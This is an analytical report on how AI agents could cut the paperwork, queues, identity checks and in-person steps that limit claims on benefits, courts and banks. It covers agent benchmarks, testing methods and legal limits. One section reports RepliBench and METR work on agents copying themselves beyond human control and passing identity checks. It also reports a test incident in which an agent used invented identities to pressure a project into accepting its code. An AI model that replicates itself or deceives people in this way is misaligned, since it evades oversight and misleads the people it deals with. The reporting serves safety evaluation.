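The Pennsylvania and Massachusetts results give two rough estimates of the rise. For an assistant that people have to ask for help, the best comparison is the phone line, which raised enrolment from 11% with the letter alone to 18%, an increase of about two-thirds. For an agent with standing permission to claim whatever its user is entitled to, automatic enrolment is a closer comparison, and reversing a 33% fall means an increase of about half. The two programmes served different people, so the larger increase from the phone line doesn't show that asking works better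 than acting automatically. But both results suggest a large but not overwhelming increase.

Eligibility also limits how much a benefit programme can grow. If a share t of eligible people already claim, full take-up would increase the number of recipients by (1 − t) / t. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo report that 42% of eligible older people were enrolled in SNAP in 2012, compared with 83% of all eligible people. Full enrolment would have raised the number of older recipients by 138% but the total by only about 20%. An estimated 90% of eligible people who filed a return already claimed the tax credit, so the number of claimants among filers could grow by at most 11%.

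These ceilings apply to people who qualify, but an institution also has to deal with those who don't. In the example with 1,000 potential applicants, rejections grew much faster than awards. Complaints, court claims and requests for information have no comparable ceiling, because one person can submit many of them. Officials already attribute some recent surges in these submissions to AI. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the services most exposed in the near term are those where a lot of money is at stake and complicated submissions have kept demand down. The field studies probably understate how far volume could rise in such services, because they follow people claiming a single benefit for themselves.

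A reasonable objection is that an agent acts for a person, so human inattention still limits how much it does if that person never opens the letter or thinks to ask. The low response to the Pennsylvania letters supports this view. Current use does too, since only about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are classified as help dealing with government in one analysis cited by Schmitz and colleagues. In the short run, people's lack of awareness may limit agents more than the forms do.

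That restraint depends on the user having to start the process. An agent that reads its user's email and checks for entitlements needs her permission only once, and her attention matters much less after that. Companies also have a reason to start the process for her. Claims management firms already submit large numbers of standard claims for delayed flights and personal injuries in return for a share of the money. Such a firm can advertise for clients, ask for one signature and use software to prepare and submit the claim. The letter that 70% of people in Pennsylvania did not act on would then reach a business with a financial interest in acting on it.

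### What an agent cannot take over

The same studies show which parts of the work would remain. The table lists what a capable agent could have done in each study, assuming it had access to the person's mail and records and the institution accepted what it sent.

| What deterred people | What an agent could have done | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Dense tax-credit letters (Bhargava and Manoli) | Read the letter, check eligibility, complete the worksheet | The filer's signature |
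| SNAP applications (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo) | Fill in the form, gather existing documents, answer queries | An interview, proof of identity and income, up to 30 days' processing in most cases |
| Closed disability offices (Deshpande and Li) | Explain the rules, prepare the claim, chase its progress | Medical evidence, an examiner's decision, the queue |
| Monthly reports in Arkansas (Sommers and colleagues) | Remember the deadline and submit the report | 80 hours of activity a month, or grounds for an exemption |
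| Choosing a health plan (Shepard and Wagner) | Compare the plans and choose one | Very little, if the person trusts the choice |

The amount of friction that an agent can't remove varies greatly. An agent could have removed nearly all of it in Massachusetts and most of it in Arkansas, where almost everyone who failed to file the required reports already satisfied the rule. It would have helped much less with a disability claim that depended on medical evidence.

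Proof requirements are the friction that agents are least able to remove. Cai and colleagues distinguish a hassle from an impossible requirement, and an agent reduces only the hassle. It can find a payslip in an inbox and attach it to a form in seconds, but if the employer paid in cash and kept no records, it is no better placed than its user. For an agent without a principal, proving that it is a particular person is an impossible requirement, so p is zero however little work the application takes to prepare.

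Applicants still have to spend their own time on any step they must attend, even if an agent has done everything else. SNAP applicants, for example, must be interviewed, though often by phone. As with small claims hearings, this requirement is the greatest burden for someone with many claims. Once preparation takes almost no effort, interviews and appointments would do more of the screening that forms do now. The result from Indonesia suggests that they might screen better than a confusing form, although travelling to an office is also much harder for someone who is ill or has no car.

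Fees also remain when an agent does the paperwork, and they add directly to the cost in the formula. In the earlier example, an agent reduced the hassle of applying for a $300 benefit to $5, and the threshold for applying fell to 1.7%. A non-refundable $50 fee would raise the total cost to $55 and the threshold to about 18%, so roughly 817 of the 1,000 potential applicants would apply instead of 983. A $195 fee would return the threshold to 67%. A better agent can reduce the hours spent on forms but not the fee for each application, so a fee also restrains a company that files thousands. But $50 matters far more to a poor applicant than to a rich one, and it would deter some people with good claims.

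An agent can stay on hold all afternoon and check a claim every morning for a year, so waiting no longer has to take up the applicant's attention. Delay still makes a benefit less valuable to her if she needs it for this month's rent. The change also affects the institution, because people who give up shorten the queue for everyone else. If 54% of the fall in disability applications came from congestion, then about one potential applicant in 20 near a closed office stayed away for that reason. Agents would keep their places where human applicants would have given up, and the queue would go on growing until the institution processed cases faster or limited how many it accepted.

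## How to test whether agents can complete forms, websites and phone calls

The small claims table is based on the assumption that an agent would finish all the information, writing and submission work assigned to it. Only tests of agents can show whether it can, because software fails for different reasons than people do. Recorded surges in AI-assisted requests don't show this, since people mostly used the AI to write text and dealt with the website themselves.

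### How an agent works through a website

An agent has to use a website built for people roughly as a person would. It takes a screenshot or reads the page's code, chooses an action such as clicking a button or typing a date, and then checks how the page changed. It repeats this until it judges the task finished. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) ran agents this way on long office tasks, with a screenshot at each step, a three-second pause after each action and a limit of 500 steps.

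Some agents avoid much of the clicking by writing code that edits files or sends data straight to a service. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, file and API operations, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between these and the visible interface. Working through code is efficient, but GPT-5.5 did worse when a rule appeared only on the screen. A warning beside a box on an application form could cause the same problem.

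### How small error rates add up

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability r, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without an error is:

chance of no errors = rⁿ

At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 60-step form without an error about 55% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 94% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task in OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. Over that many steps, the chance of finishing without an error falls to 4% at 99% reliability and 73% at 99.9%.

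Agents can also correct their mistakes. If e is the error rate per step and the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance of a correct result over n steps becomes (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. The agents in OSWorld 2.0, however, devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovery and repair. A website can catch some errors, such as an impossible date, but it will accept a wrong date that is plausible.

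### What the newest tests of computer use found

Agents now do very well on short tasks. The original OSWorld has 369 of them, and the median task takes a person about two minutes. People completed 72.4%, according to Walker's *OSWorld 2026*, while the best agent completed about 12% in January 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists the best agent at 90.2% by August 2026. The human and agent scores are not exactly comparable, because the human figure dates from the original release and XLANG Lab corrected faulty tasks in July 2025, according to its *OSWorld* page.

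OSWorld 2.0 is a better guide to paperwork. It contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and its 31 websites include an insurance claim portal and a visa application portal. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old reimbursement website. It must read the policy, take the right amounts from a pile of receipts, match them to bank charges and emails, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email then changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency in the records.

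OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints (about 27 per task) that an agent passes. Epoch AI explains that the stricter score counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. By August, Claude Opus 5 had completed 44.3%, with a partial score of 77.7%, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

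A more recent model is faster, though its score is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% at roughly 40 simulated minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for the company's previous model. The new model is slightly behind Claude Opus 5 if 72.6% is a partial score, but far ahead if it is the share of tasks completed.

XLANG Lab had two people work through every task and removed any that remained impossible or ambiguous. People can therefore do the tasks, but this check doesn't measure how often ordinary applicants would succeed, since some would surely miss the email or misread a receipt.

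The two scores for Claude Opus 5 also show that the independence assumption is badly wrong. If an agent had an independent 78% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass all of them in about one task in a thousand. Claude Opus 5 passed all of them in 44% of tasks, and the scores imply that it passed an average of about 60% of them in the rest. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks. This makes its success on one portal weak evidence about another, so a tester needs results from the portal in question.

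An application that is 60% right may be worse than none, since the applicant can lose her fee or sign a false statement. But someone who can spot the errors may still save a lot of time by starting from the agent's draft. Partial scores help estimate the time saved, and completion rates measure what an agent can do unsupervised.

The agents in the June tests could click and type competently, but they failed because they forgot instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Guessing should be the easiest of these failures to prevent when the agent has a user who answers its questions.

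### Why agents do better at other long tasks

Agents can already handle much longer tasks in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, time horizons were about an hour on mostly software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

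*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even if a 27-hour horizon is really 12 hours, it is many times the length of a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than half of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in August. The exact ratio is not very informative because the models and scoring differ. One likely reason for the gap is that a programmer's agent can run its code and see it fail within seconds, while an applicant's agent may not learn of a mistake until a rejection letter arrives.

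The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026) points out that Anthropic ran these newer tests itself. It also notes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. Those workflows are closer to form filling than most freelance projects are.

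Cost also affects how many people would use an agent. Each OSWorld 2.0 attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72, so each completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks but was cheaper, at about $196 per completed task. The earlier example of a $300 benefit assumed an agent would cut the hassle of applying from $200 to $5. At June prices, an agent that needed this much computing to apply would have made applying more expensive.

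These prices are falling fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The benchmark has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, performed in real software (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Many application forms are also far shorter than the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so they cost less to complete.

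### Forms and tax returns

Agents struggled to fill in forms as recently as 2025. *FormGym* (2025) gave agents a blank form and a description of a person that contained the answers. Standard agents scored close to zero, mainly because they could not put the text in the right box. *FormFactory* (2025) tested agents on 20 web forms from eight fields, including finance and healthcare. Both studies predate the current models by more than a year. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra shows the model filling in Form 1040, the main American income tax return, and handling an appointment with a motor vehicle department. OpenAI chose these demonstrations, so they show that the model can do the tasks but not how often it fails.

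*TaxCalcBench* (2025) is a more useful test. It contains invented tax returns that human experts prepared and conventional tax software verified. The software scores 100% by definition, and there is no separate human baseline because the experts' returns are the answer key.

*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026) gave 51 of these returns to current models. Working directly from the taxpayer's details and the official instructions, GPT-6 got every assessed figure right in 38% of returns. Web search raised that to 66%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 64% with search and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 48%. GPT-6 with search got 89% of individual figures right, but a taxpayer needs the whole return to be correct, so scoring by individual figure would make the model look much more useful than it is.

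The models did far better when they wrote a program to calculate the tax than when they calculated it themselves. Han and colleagues had them write a small function for each box on the form, following the official instructions for that box. The researchers ran the program on practice returns, compared every box with the right answer, and had the model rewrite any function that was wrong. They then tested the program on the TaxCalcBench returns, which the model had never seen. GPT-6's first program got 95% of these returns right, and its repaired program got 100%.

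Not every model achieved this. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 92.5% with ordinary debugging but only 72.5% with the method that Han and colleagues designed. The comparison between the models working directly and the programs is also approximate. The paper gives 51 as the number of returns, but its percentages fit 50 returns for the models and 40 for the programs. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the gap between 66% and 100%.

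The result matters for other paperwork with fixed rules, such as benefit calculations. Once somebody has a correct program, an agent can use it for every applicant without risking new arithmetic mistakes. But the agent still needs the right inputs. TaxCalcBench supplies them all and ends when the return is complete, so it doesn't test whether an agent can find the payslips or sign and file the return.

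### A pilot with caseworkers

Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications* describes an agent for benefit applications that Nava Labs, Benefit Navigator and First 5 Riverside worked on together in Riverside County, California. The agent helps caseworkers, who spend much of their time entering the same details into several forms. It analyses the available information about a family, fills in the forms in advance and flags anything missing. It then prepares the application for approval and tracks its progress.

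The team reported lessons from building the agent rather than completion or error rates. Caseworkers struggled with repeated data entry and complicated family circumstances, and the team thought in-person support was still essential. Charna Widby, assistant director of First 5 Riverside County, said governments find it hard to trust things "outside of their comfort zone". The team wanted to make form filling easier for caseworkers without replacing them, so it built in human oversight from the start. We therefore can't tell from the pilot whether the agent could have completed an application alone. If a caseworker approves every application, that is a decision about responsibility, and a more capable model would not remove the need for approval.

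### How to run a test on a real portal

Most benchmarks use copies of websites. FormFactory runs on a purpose-built platform because testing on real ones is often impractical, and XLANG Lab hosted its own websites to avoid layouts that change and tools that block software. Using copies makes the tests repeatable but removes some of the friction. A high score shows that an agent could use a similar website if the institution gave it access.

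To learn how agents fare with a particular institution, a tester needs its permission to use the real portal. Invented applications would waste officials' time and might break the law, so it is best to practise on the institution's own test copy and then submit a smaller number of genuine cases. Each genuine case needs a person who agrees to let the agent act for them, such as a tenant who is owed a deposit. That person should read what the agent will send in their name before it goes, because they are responsible for any false statement. The tester should record the agent's version before that person corrects it.

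Some similar applicants should complete the same form without an agent. If a fifth of them make a serious mistake, an agent that makes a serious mistake in a tenth of cases is an improvement.

The tester should count wrong answers, abandoned sessions and human interventions separately, and record the cause of each intervention.

| What happens | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prepares a false or incomplete application | It enters the wrong date for the end of a tenancy | Wrong answer |
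| The agent stops, repeats itself or runs out of time | It can't make a date menu work | Abandoned session |
| The agent asks for a fact it can't find | The tenant paid part of the deposit in cash | Human intervention: missing information |
| A person rescues the agent | The tenant uploads a file for it | Human intervention: ability |
| The institution requires a person | The portal asks for a selfie | Human intervention: requirement |
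| The portal blocks software | The agent can't get past the login page | Abandoned session: access refused |

A single success rate would hide the most important differences between agents. Suppose two agents each complete 80 out of 100 applications correctly. One abandons 18 and gets 2 wrong, while the other abandons 2 and gets 18 wrong. The first agent's users know which 18 applications they have to finish themselves, but the second agent's users have to check all 98 completed applications to find the 18 with errors. If each check took an hour, checking would cancel much of the saving from automation.

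The reasons people had to intervene show how long the remaining limit might last. Better models should need rescuing less often and give up on fewer date menus, but if an agent needs help only with the identity-check selfie, a more capable model won't remove that need. Meow's agent is in that position, if the company describes it accurately.

The tester should check the record the institution receives instead of relying on the agent's report of success. Automatic scoring can also be wrong. In an example from XLANG Lab, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but an agent can pass with a driving route if the scoring program checks only the places along the way. A scoring program can also reject a correct answer because of harmless formatting. A person should therefore read a sample of both the passes and the failures.

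Testers need to check for side effects separately from task completion. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a software project as instructed but exposed a secret key in one of the files. An agent that attaches a complete bank statement when the form needs only one line of it makes the same kind of mistake, even though the application may succeed.

Small trials can't establish that serious errors are rare. If an agent makes no errors in n independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for its true error rate is roughly 3/n. Twenty perfect applications are therefore compatible with an error rate of about 14%, and it takes about 300 to bring the upper limit below 1%. Twenty good results might be enough to reassure a tenant with one claim, but a company that plans to submit thousands needs the larger trial and should repeat at least part of it whenever the model or the portal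 changes. The best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 more than doubled between June and August, so a result from the spring can be much too pessimistic by the autumn.

### Phone calls

Phone calls need a separate test, because OSWorld 2.0 and TaxCalcBench don't include them. On a call, an agent has to work out what the other person said, choose a reply and speak it before that person loses patience. It may also have to press keys to get through a menu and recognise when the hold music has stopped and a person is speaking. If it mishears an amount, it can't scroll back to check, but it can ask the official to repeat it.

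The same three counts work for calls, with a few additions. The tester should record time on hold separately from time in conversation, because only conversation takes up an official's time. The tester should also check every important fact the agent takes from the call, such as a deadline or a reference number, against the institution's own record. The agent should say at the start that it is software and whom it represents, because otherwise the trial would measure how well it can pass for its user.

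An official may refuse to discuss the case with anyone except the user. If the user joins briefly to confirm that the agent may speak for her and the call continues, the tester should record a human intervention that the institution required. If the official still refuses, the session has failed because the institution did not recognise the delegation, however well the agent speaks.

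## How to judge identity checks, signatures and in-person steps

An official who won't discuss a case with an agent may be unsure whose case it is, whether that person gave the agent permission, or who would be responsible for a false statement. Institutions use different checks to settle these questions, and a check that settles one often leaves the others open. A founder's selfie, for example, shows the bank who she is but not what she has allowed her agent to do.

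### What each check establishes

The main American reference is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidelines set requirements for federal agencies that deal online with users such as employees or private individuals. NIST rates identity proofing and authentication on separate scales, because a service can be strict about one and relaxed about the other.

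Identity proofing normally happens once, when a person enrols. She provides evidence such as a passport, and the service checks that the document is genuine, that its details match reliable records and that she is the person it describes. At NIST's highest level, she must attend a session at a physical site with a trained staff member, who collects a biometric such as a fingerprint.

Authentication happens at every login and establishes that whoever is logging in controls the account's password, phone or key. NIST's middle level requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a device. The highest requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device. Someone can use such a key for an account opened under a pseudonym, so strong authentication doesn't mean the service knows who its user is.

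NIST's third scale covers federation, in which one organisation relies on a login or identity check that another has carried out. For example, a British company director can prove her identity through GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared login service, and Companies House accepts the result.

Authorisation determines what an account may do. A bookkeeper and a finance director can log in to the same bank with equally strong credentials, but the bank may allow the bookkeeper only to prepare payments and the director to approve them. The company and its bank set these permissions, which NIST's scales don't cover.

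None of these checks shows whether a person or her software is acting after login. The service knows who owns the account and attributes any clicks and data from it to her. It can ask her to log in again, which NIST recommends at least once a day at the middle assurance level, but that shows only that she was available at that moment. To know whether software is acting, the service needs the agent to identify itself, which new credentials for agents are meant to make possible.

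Many websites also try to keep software from opening accounts. Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall*, a post by the AI agents that run a small web studio, describes how sign-up forms repeatedly stopped them. A person needed about two minutes to open each account, and the agents then used it without help. This is one studio's anecdote, but Meow describes its bank accounts similarly. In both cases the check happens when the account is opened and has little effect on the work that follows.

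### What a bank has to know about its customer

American banks must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people who own or control it. These "know-your-customer" rules then require the bank to understand what the account is for and to monitor it for activity that doesn't fit.

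Monitoring is the only one of these checks that covers what happens after login, and it is designed to detect suspicious transactions, not software. A program that pays the usual suppliers on the usual dates looks much like the bookkeeper who used to pay them. An agent doing legitimate work could still trigger it. If a company's agent starts making hundreds of small payments at night, the bank may freeze the account until a person explains them.

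Under American rules, when someone opens an account for a civic club that has no legal status, the bank's customer is the individual who opens it. By the same reasoning, if someone opens an account "for" an AI agent, the customer is whoever opened it. Under British rules, if someone acts for a customer, the bank must confirm that the customer authorised them and also verify the representative's own identity. An AI agent has no such identity, so a bank that treated it as a representative could not complete the identity check. It is much easier for the bank to treat the agent as a tool that the customer uses.

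### How far one check goes

For a person willing to complete an identity check, the burden depends on how much she then does with the account. Meow's selfie check takes five minutes. If she makes one payment from the account, that works out to five minutes per payment, but if her agent prepares 300 payments, it works out to one second each. The check limits how many accounts she can open, but it hardly limits what an agent can do with each of them.

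Judging a procedure therefore requires knowing what triggers a repeat check. A new institution will usually require its own check unless it accepts one done elsewhere. A lost phone, a change of ownership or an unusually large payment may also trigger one. An owner whose agent works with one bank for years will rarely face these checks, while an owner whose agent opens accounts at 50 institutions could face 50, which would take more than four hours at five minutes each.

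A company acts through its officers and employees. Its directors decide who may sign, and the company gives its bank a list of those people and the limit on what each may approve. The company can add a second AI agent without adding a second officer, but someone must still approve whatever exceeds the limits. If the finance director has to approve every payment over £10,000, the time she has for approvals will limit the company's agents far more than the bank's identity check does.

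An agent with no principal has nobody to pass the check for it, so its chances of passing depend on its own skill and the strength of the check.

### Why an agent cannot sign, own property or be liable

A legal person need not be human. Statutes allow a company, for example, to own property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Software is neither human nor a legal person. American common law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an AI "agent" is not an agent in the legal sense of someone with authority to act for another.

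A signature ties a document to a person who intends to stand by it. Software can type a name in a box, but the intention has to come from a person. America's E-SIGN Act of 2000 still allows automated systems to form contracts, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person being bound. If a company sets up an agent to order paper, the company has to pay for the paper the agent orders.

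Similarly, a program may control a cryptocurrency wallet because it holds the key, but it has no legal right to the money and cannot sue to recover it if someone takes it. A court also cannot fine or imprison a program that causes harm, which is why a statement "under penalty of perjury" needs a human signer. The penalty gives the signer a reason to read the statement before signing.

It is still unclear which human or company is responsible. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) considers an agent that posts a job on a marketplace and a worker who accepts it. The agent has no legal identity, so the worker's contract must be with the developer who built the agent, the account's owner or the marketplace. The answer may matter a great deal to a worker who hasn't been paid. Responsibility is usually simpler to establish for an ordinary principal, because she opened the account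 and told the agent what to do.

Legislators could give AI agents their own legal status, as they did with companies, but an agent would still fail a bank's identity checks unless the rules on whom a bank must identify changed too.

### Powers of attorney and registered representatives

The law has long allowed one person to act for another. In a power of attorney, a person (here too called the "principal") authorises someone else, the "attorney", to act for her in one transaction or across her affairs. The attorney signs on her behalf, and she is bound by what the attorney does within the authority she gave. The attorney must act in good faith and stay within that authority, among other duties.

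Software can't take on the duties of someone who holds a power of attorney. A British lasting power of attorney, which stays in force if the person who grants it loses the capacity to make decisions, must go to an adult or, for financial matters, an adult or a trust corporation. But the holder may use software for the paperwork. A daughter who manages her father's finances can have an AI agent prepare his tax return, and she remains responsible for what she signs.

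An institution may also reject a valid power of attorney. The US Social Security Administration, for example, doesn't accept one as authority to manage someone's benefits. It instead appoints its own "representative payee", who must account for the money. Delegation to software faces the same obstacle, since a person's permission does little if the institution decides for itself who can represent them.

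Registration gives institutions a list of who may act for others. Britain's Authorised Corporate Service Providers are firms, such as accountants and company formation specialists, that Companies House has registered to verify identities and file documents for clients. They must already be supervised for compliance with anti-money-laundering rules, so a firm that files carelessly puts its business at risk. The IRS lets taxpayers appoint representatives, who are usually lawyers, accountants or IRS-licensed tax advisers.

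Having a professional check and sign an agent's work may be the easiest lawful way for agents to handle large volumes, because the institution doesn't have to recognise the agent. Suppose an accountant takes an hour to prepare and check a filing. If an agent prepares it and she spends five minutes checking, she can file 12 times as many in a day, limited by how many she is willing to sign. The client must still pay for her judgement and the risk of penalties she takes on, so the price may fall by much less than the time.

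### Tests of agents that have no principal

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures skills that an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help, such as passing know-your-customer checks and buying computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the benchmark's evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

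The tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in sequence undetected. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto other machines and stay there. So the financial checks, at least in simplified form, were not the main obstacle. The overall score of 60% combines very different skills, so it doesn't measure the chance of getting past a bank.

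METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents spread and support themselves outside human control, reached a similar conclusion by argument instead of testing. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication once agents were capable enough, though identity checks would be one obstacle among several.

AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that we can't conclude from the figures that current models would fail.

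AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July cyber test in which agents with open internet access and some safety filters off took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent used invented online identities to press an open software project to accept its code, but a human reviewer refused, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. The incident shows that an agent may try to claim a false identity without being asked to. It is weak evidence about banks, which check identities much more carefully than such projects do.

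An ownerless agent that passed an identity check could still lose the account at any time if the bank discovered that the account was in someone else's name. Identity checks are therefore better seen as a recurring risk for such an agent than as a one-time barrier.

### What in-person steps protect

Institutions require people to appear in person for different reasons. Staff can examine an original document and compare a face with a photograph. A notary watching someone sign can ask whether the signer understands the document and look for signs of coercion, although many American states now allow notaries to do this by video. A judge can question a plaintiff about details that a written statement would have left out.

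Presence also limits volume, even where nobody intended it to. A person can be in only one place at a time, and an office has a fixed number of desks. Its daily capacity is:

people seen = desks × minutes open ÷ minutes per appointment

An office with six desks, open for seven hours, can see 126 people a day if each appointment takes 20 minutes. Suppose 120 people a day used to apply, and agents raise the number to 180 by making the forms easy. The queue grows by 54 people a day. After 20 working days, 1,080 people are waiting, and a new applicant waits more than eight working days for an appointment. Agents have not made appointments any faster, so the office must add desks, shorten appointments or let the queue keep growing.

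How much a requirement for a human to be present limits one applicant depends heavily on whether any human can attend or only a particular one.

| Who may complete the step | Example | What it costs to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Any adult who is not involved | Handing court papers to a defendant in California | A helper's time |
| A registered professional | Verifying a British director's identity | A fee that covers the professional's time and risk |
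| Someone from the company | Attending the company's small claims hearing | An employee's time |
| The named person only | A selfie check or a sworn statement | That person's own time |

An agent with money can arrange the steps in the first two rows for its principal, but it cannot pay someone else to complete the last, because that person's presence would not establish what the institution needs to know.

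### Hiring people to turn up

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to look for people to hire on RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for that purpose. An agent can post a task through an API, choose someone nearby and pay after receiving proof of the work. Typical tasks include collecting a parcel or inspecting a shop front. In December, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles and held payments in escrow until the customer approved the result.

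Actual use is harder to establish. Landes (2026) reported in *Rent-a-Human* that hourly rates ranged from $5 to $500 soon after the launch. A $40 job to collect a parcel from a post office had attracted 30 applicants but was still not done. The site claimed more than 70,000 registered people at the time, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work there for two days and earning nothing.

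On 20 February the site had 303 advertisements with room for 12,049 workers and had received 50,953 applications, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). That is more than four applications for each place, yet customers had filled few of the places.

The best evidence on what customers want comes from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026). YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and removed those that did not advertise a task. Of the remaining 779, 48.5% required action in the physical world, and in 30.9% the customer asked the worker for some proof of identity. Customers had already cancelled 404 of the 779.

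Only 72 of the 779 listings came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and these used just 20 names. Three-quarters of the 72 required physical action, compared with 45% of listings from accounts labelled as human. This difference is consistent with agents mainly hiring people for what software cannot do, but 30 of the 72 were research fieldwork, so a few customers could account for most of it. The labels are also unreliable, because users or the platform supply them and a person may have written a task posted under an agent's name. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty in May and had only four listings between them in August.

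YeckehZaare counted advertisements, which do not show how many jobs anyone completed or paid for. RentAHuman, on the website of its investor Y Combinator, mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from the early measurements before researchers have repeated them on other platforms. It also points out that nobody has settled who is liable when an agent gives a worker unlawful or dangerous instructions.

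There is therefore no reliable market price yet for paying someone to appear in person. Any price would act like a fee, deterring small claims much more than large ones. If an agent had cut the other costs of applying to $5, paying someone $40 to visit an office would bring the total to $45. That would deter people with less than a 15% chance of getting a $300 benefit, and people with less than a 75% chance of getting a $60 one.

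However, a task's price is not useful if nobody completes the task, and the post office job suggests that finding applicants is easier than getting the work done. Older services may be more dependable. For example, an AI agent acting for a plaintiff in California can book a professional process server, whose business depends on delivering papers on time and giving the court acceptable proof.

Hiring someone to accept responsibility is different from hiring someone for an hour-long errand such as collecting a parcel. A company director takes on duties that last as long as the appointment and can be prosecuted for neglecting them. People who understand this will want much more than $40, and those who don't are at risk of exploitation. The rules also restrict the practice. For example, the IRS bans nominees who have no real control.

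### What happened when Britain added a check

Britain's identity checks for directors are an example of friction that an institution added on purpose. Until 18 November 2025, someone could become a director without proving who they were. Now nobody can form a company unless its directors have verified their identity. People with significant control, most often those who own more than a quarter of a company, must also verify theirs.

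Existing directors had up to a year to verify their identity, and had to do so by the time their company filed its next annual confirmation statement, which updates its details on the register. Companies House estimated that 6 to 7 million people would need to act. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had given Companies House their verified identity. About 62% of the transition year had passed by then, and many directors' deadlines had not yet arrived.

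By November, around 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, but fewer people, because one person can hold several appointments. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, puts compliance on 11 November at 88.1%, with another 11.4% of companies on a route to compliance or enforcement. In a survey, 86% of customers found the process straightforward.

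The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. Some of the corrections may only have fixed misspelt names. The best justification for the checks would be that they keep impostors off the register, but none of these figures measures how many they have kept off.

The cost seems modest compared with the expected benefit. If 6 to 7 million people each spend two and a half minutes on the app, they spend 250,000 to 292,000 hours in total, worth £12.5 million to £14.6 million at £50 an hour. Companies House cites an estimate that verifying every identity is worth £210 million to £400 million a year in transparency alone. The time estimate leaves out reading the letters, solving problems with documents and paying professionals, but even a cost ten times as high would be less than one year's estimated benefit.

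Enforcement has been mild so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes its first convictions, in September, when a court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs. Two had kept acting as directors and signed company accounts without verifying their identities. The third had verified his own identity but had not stopped an unverified colleague from acting.

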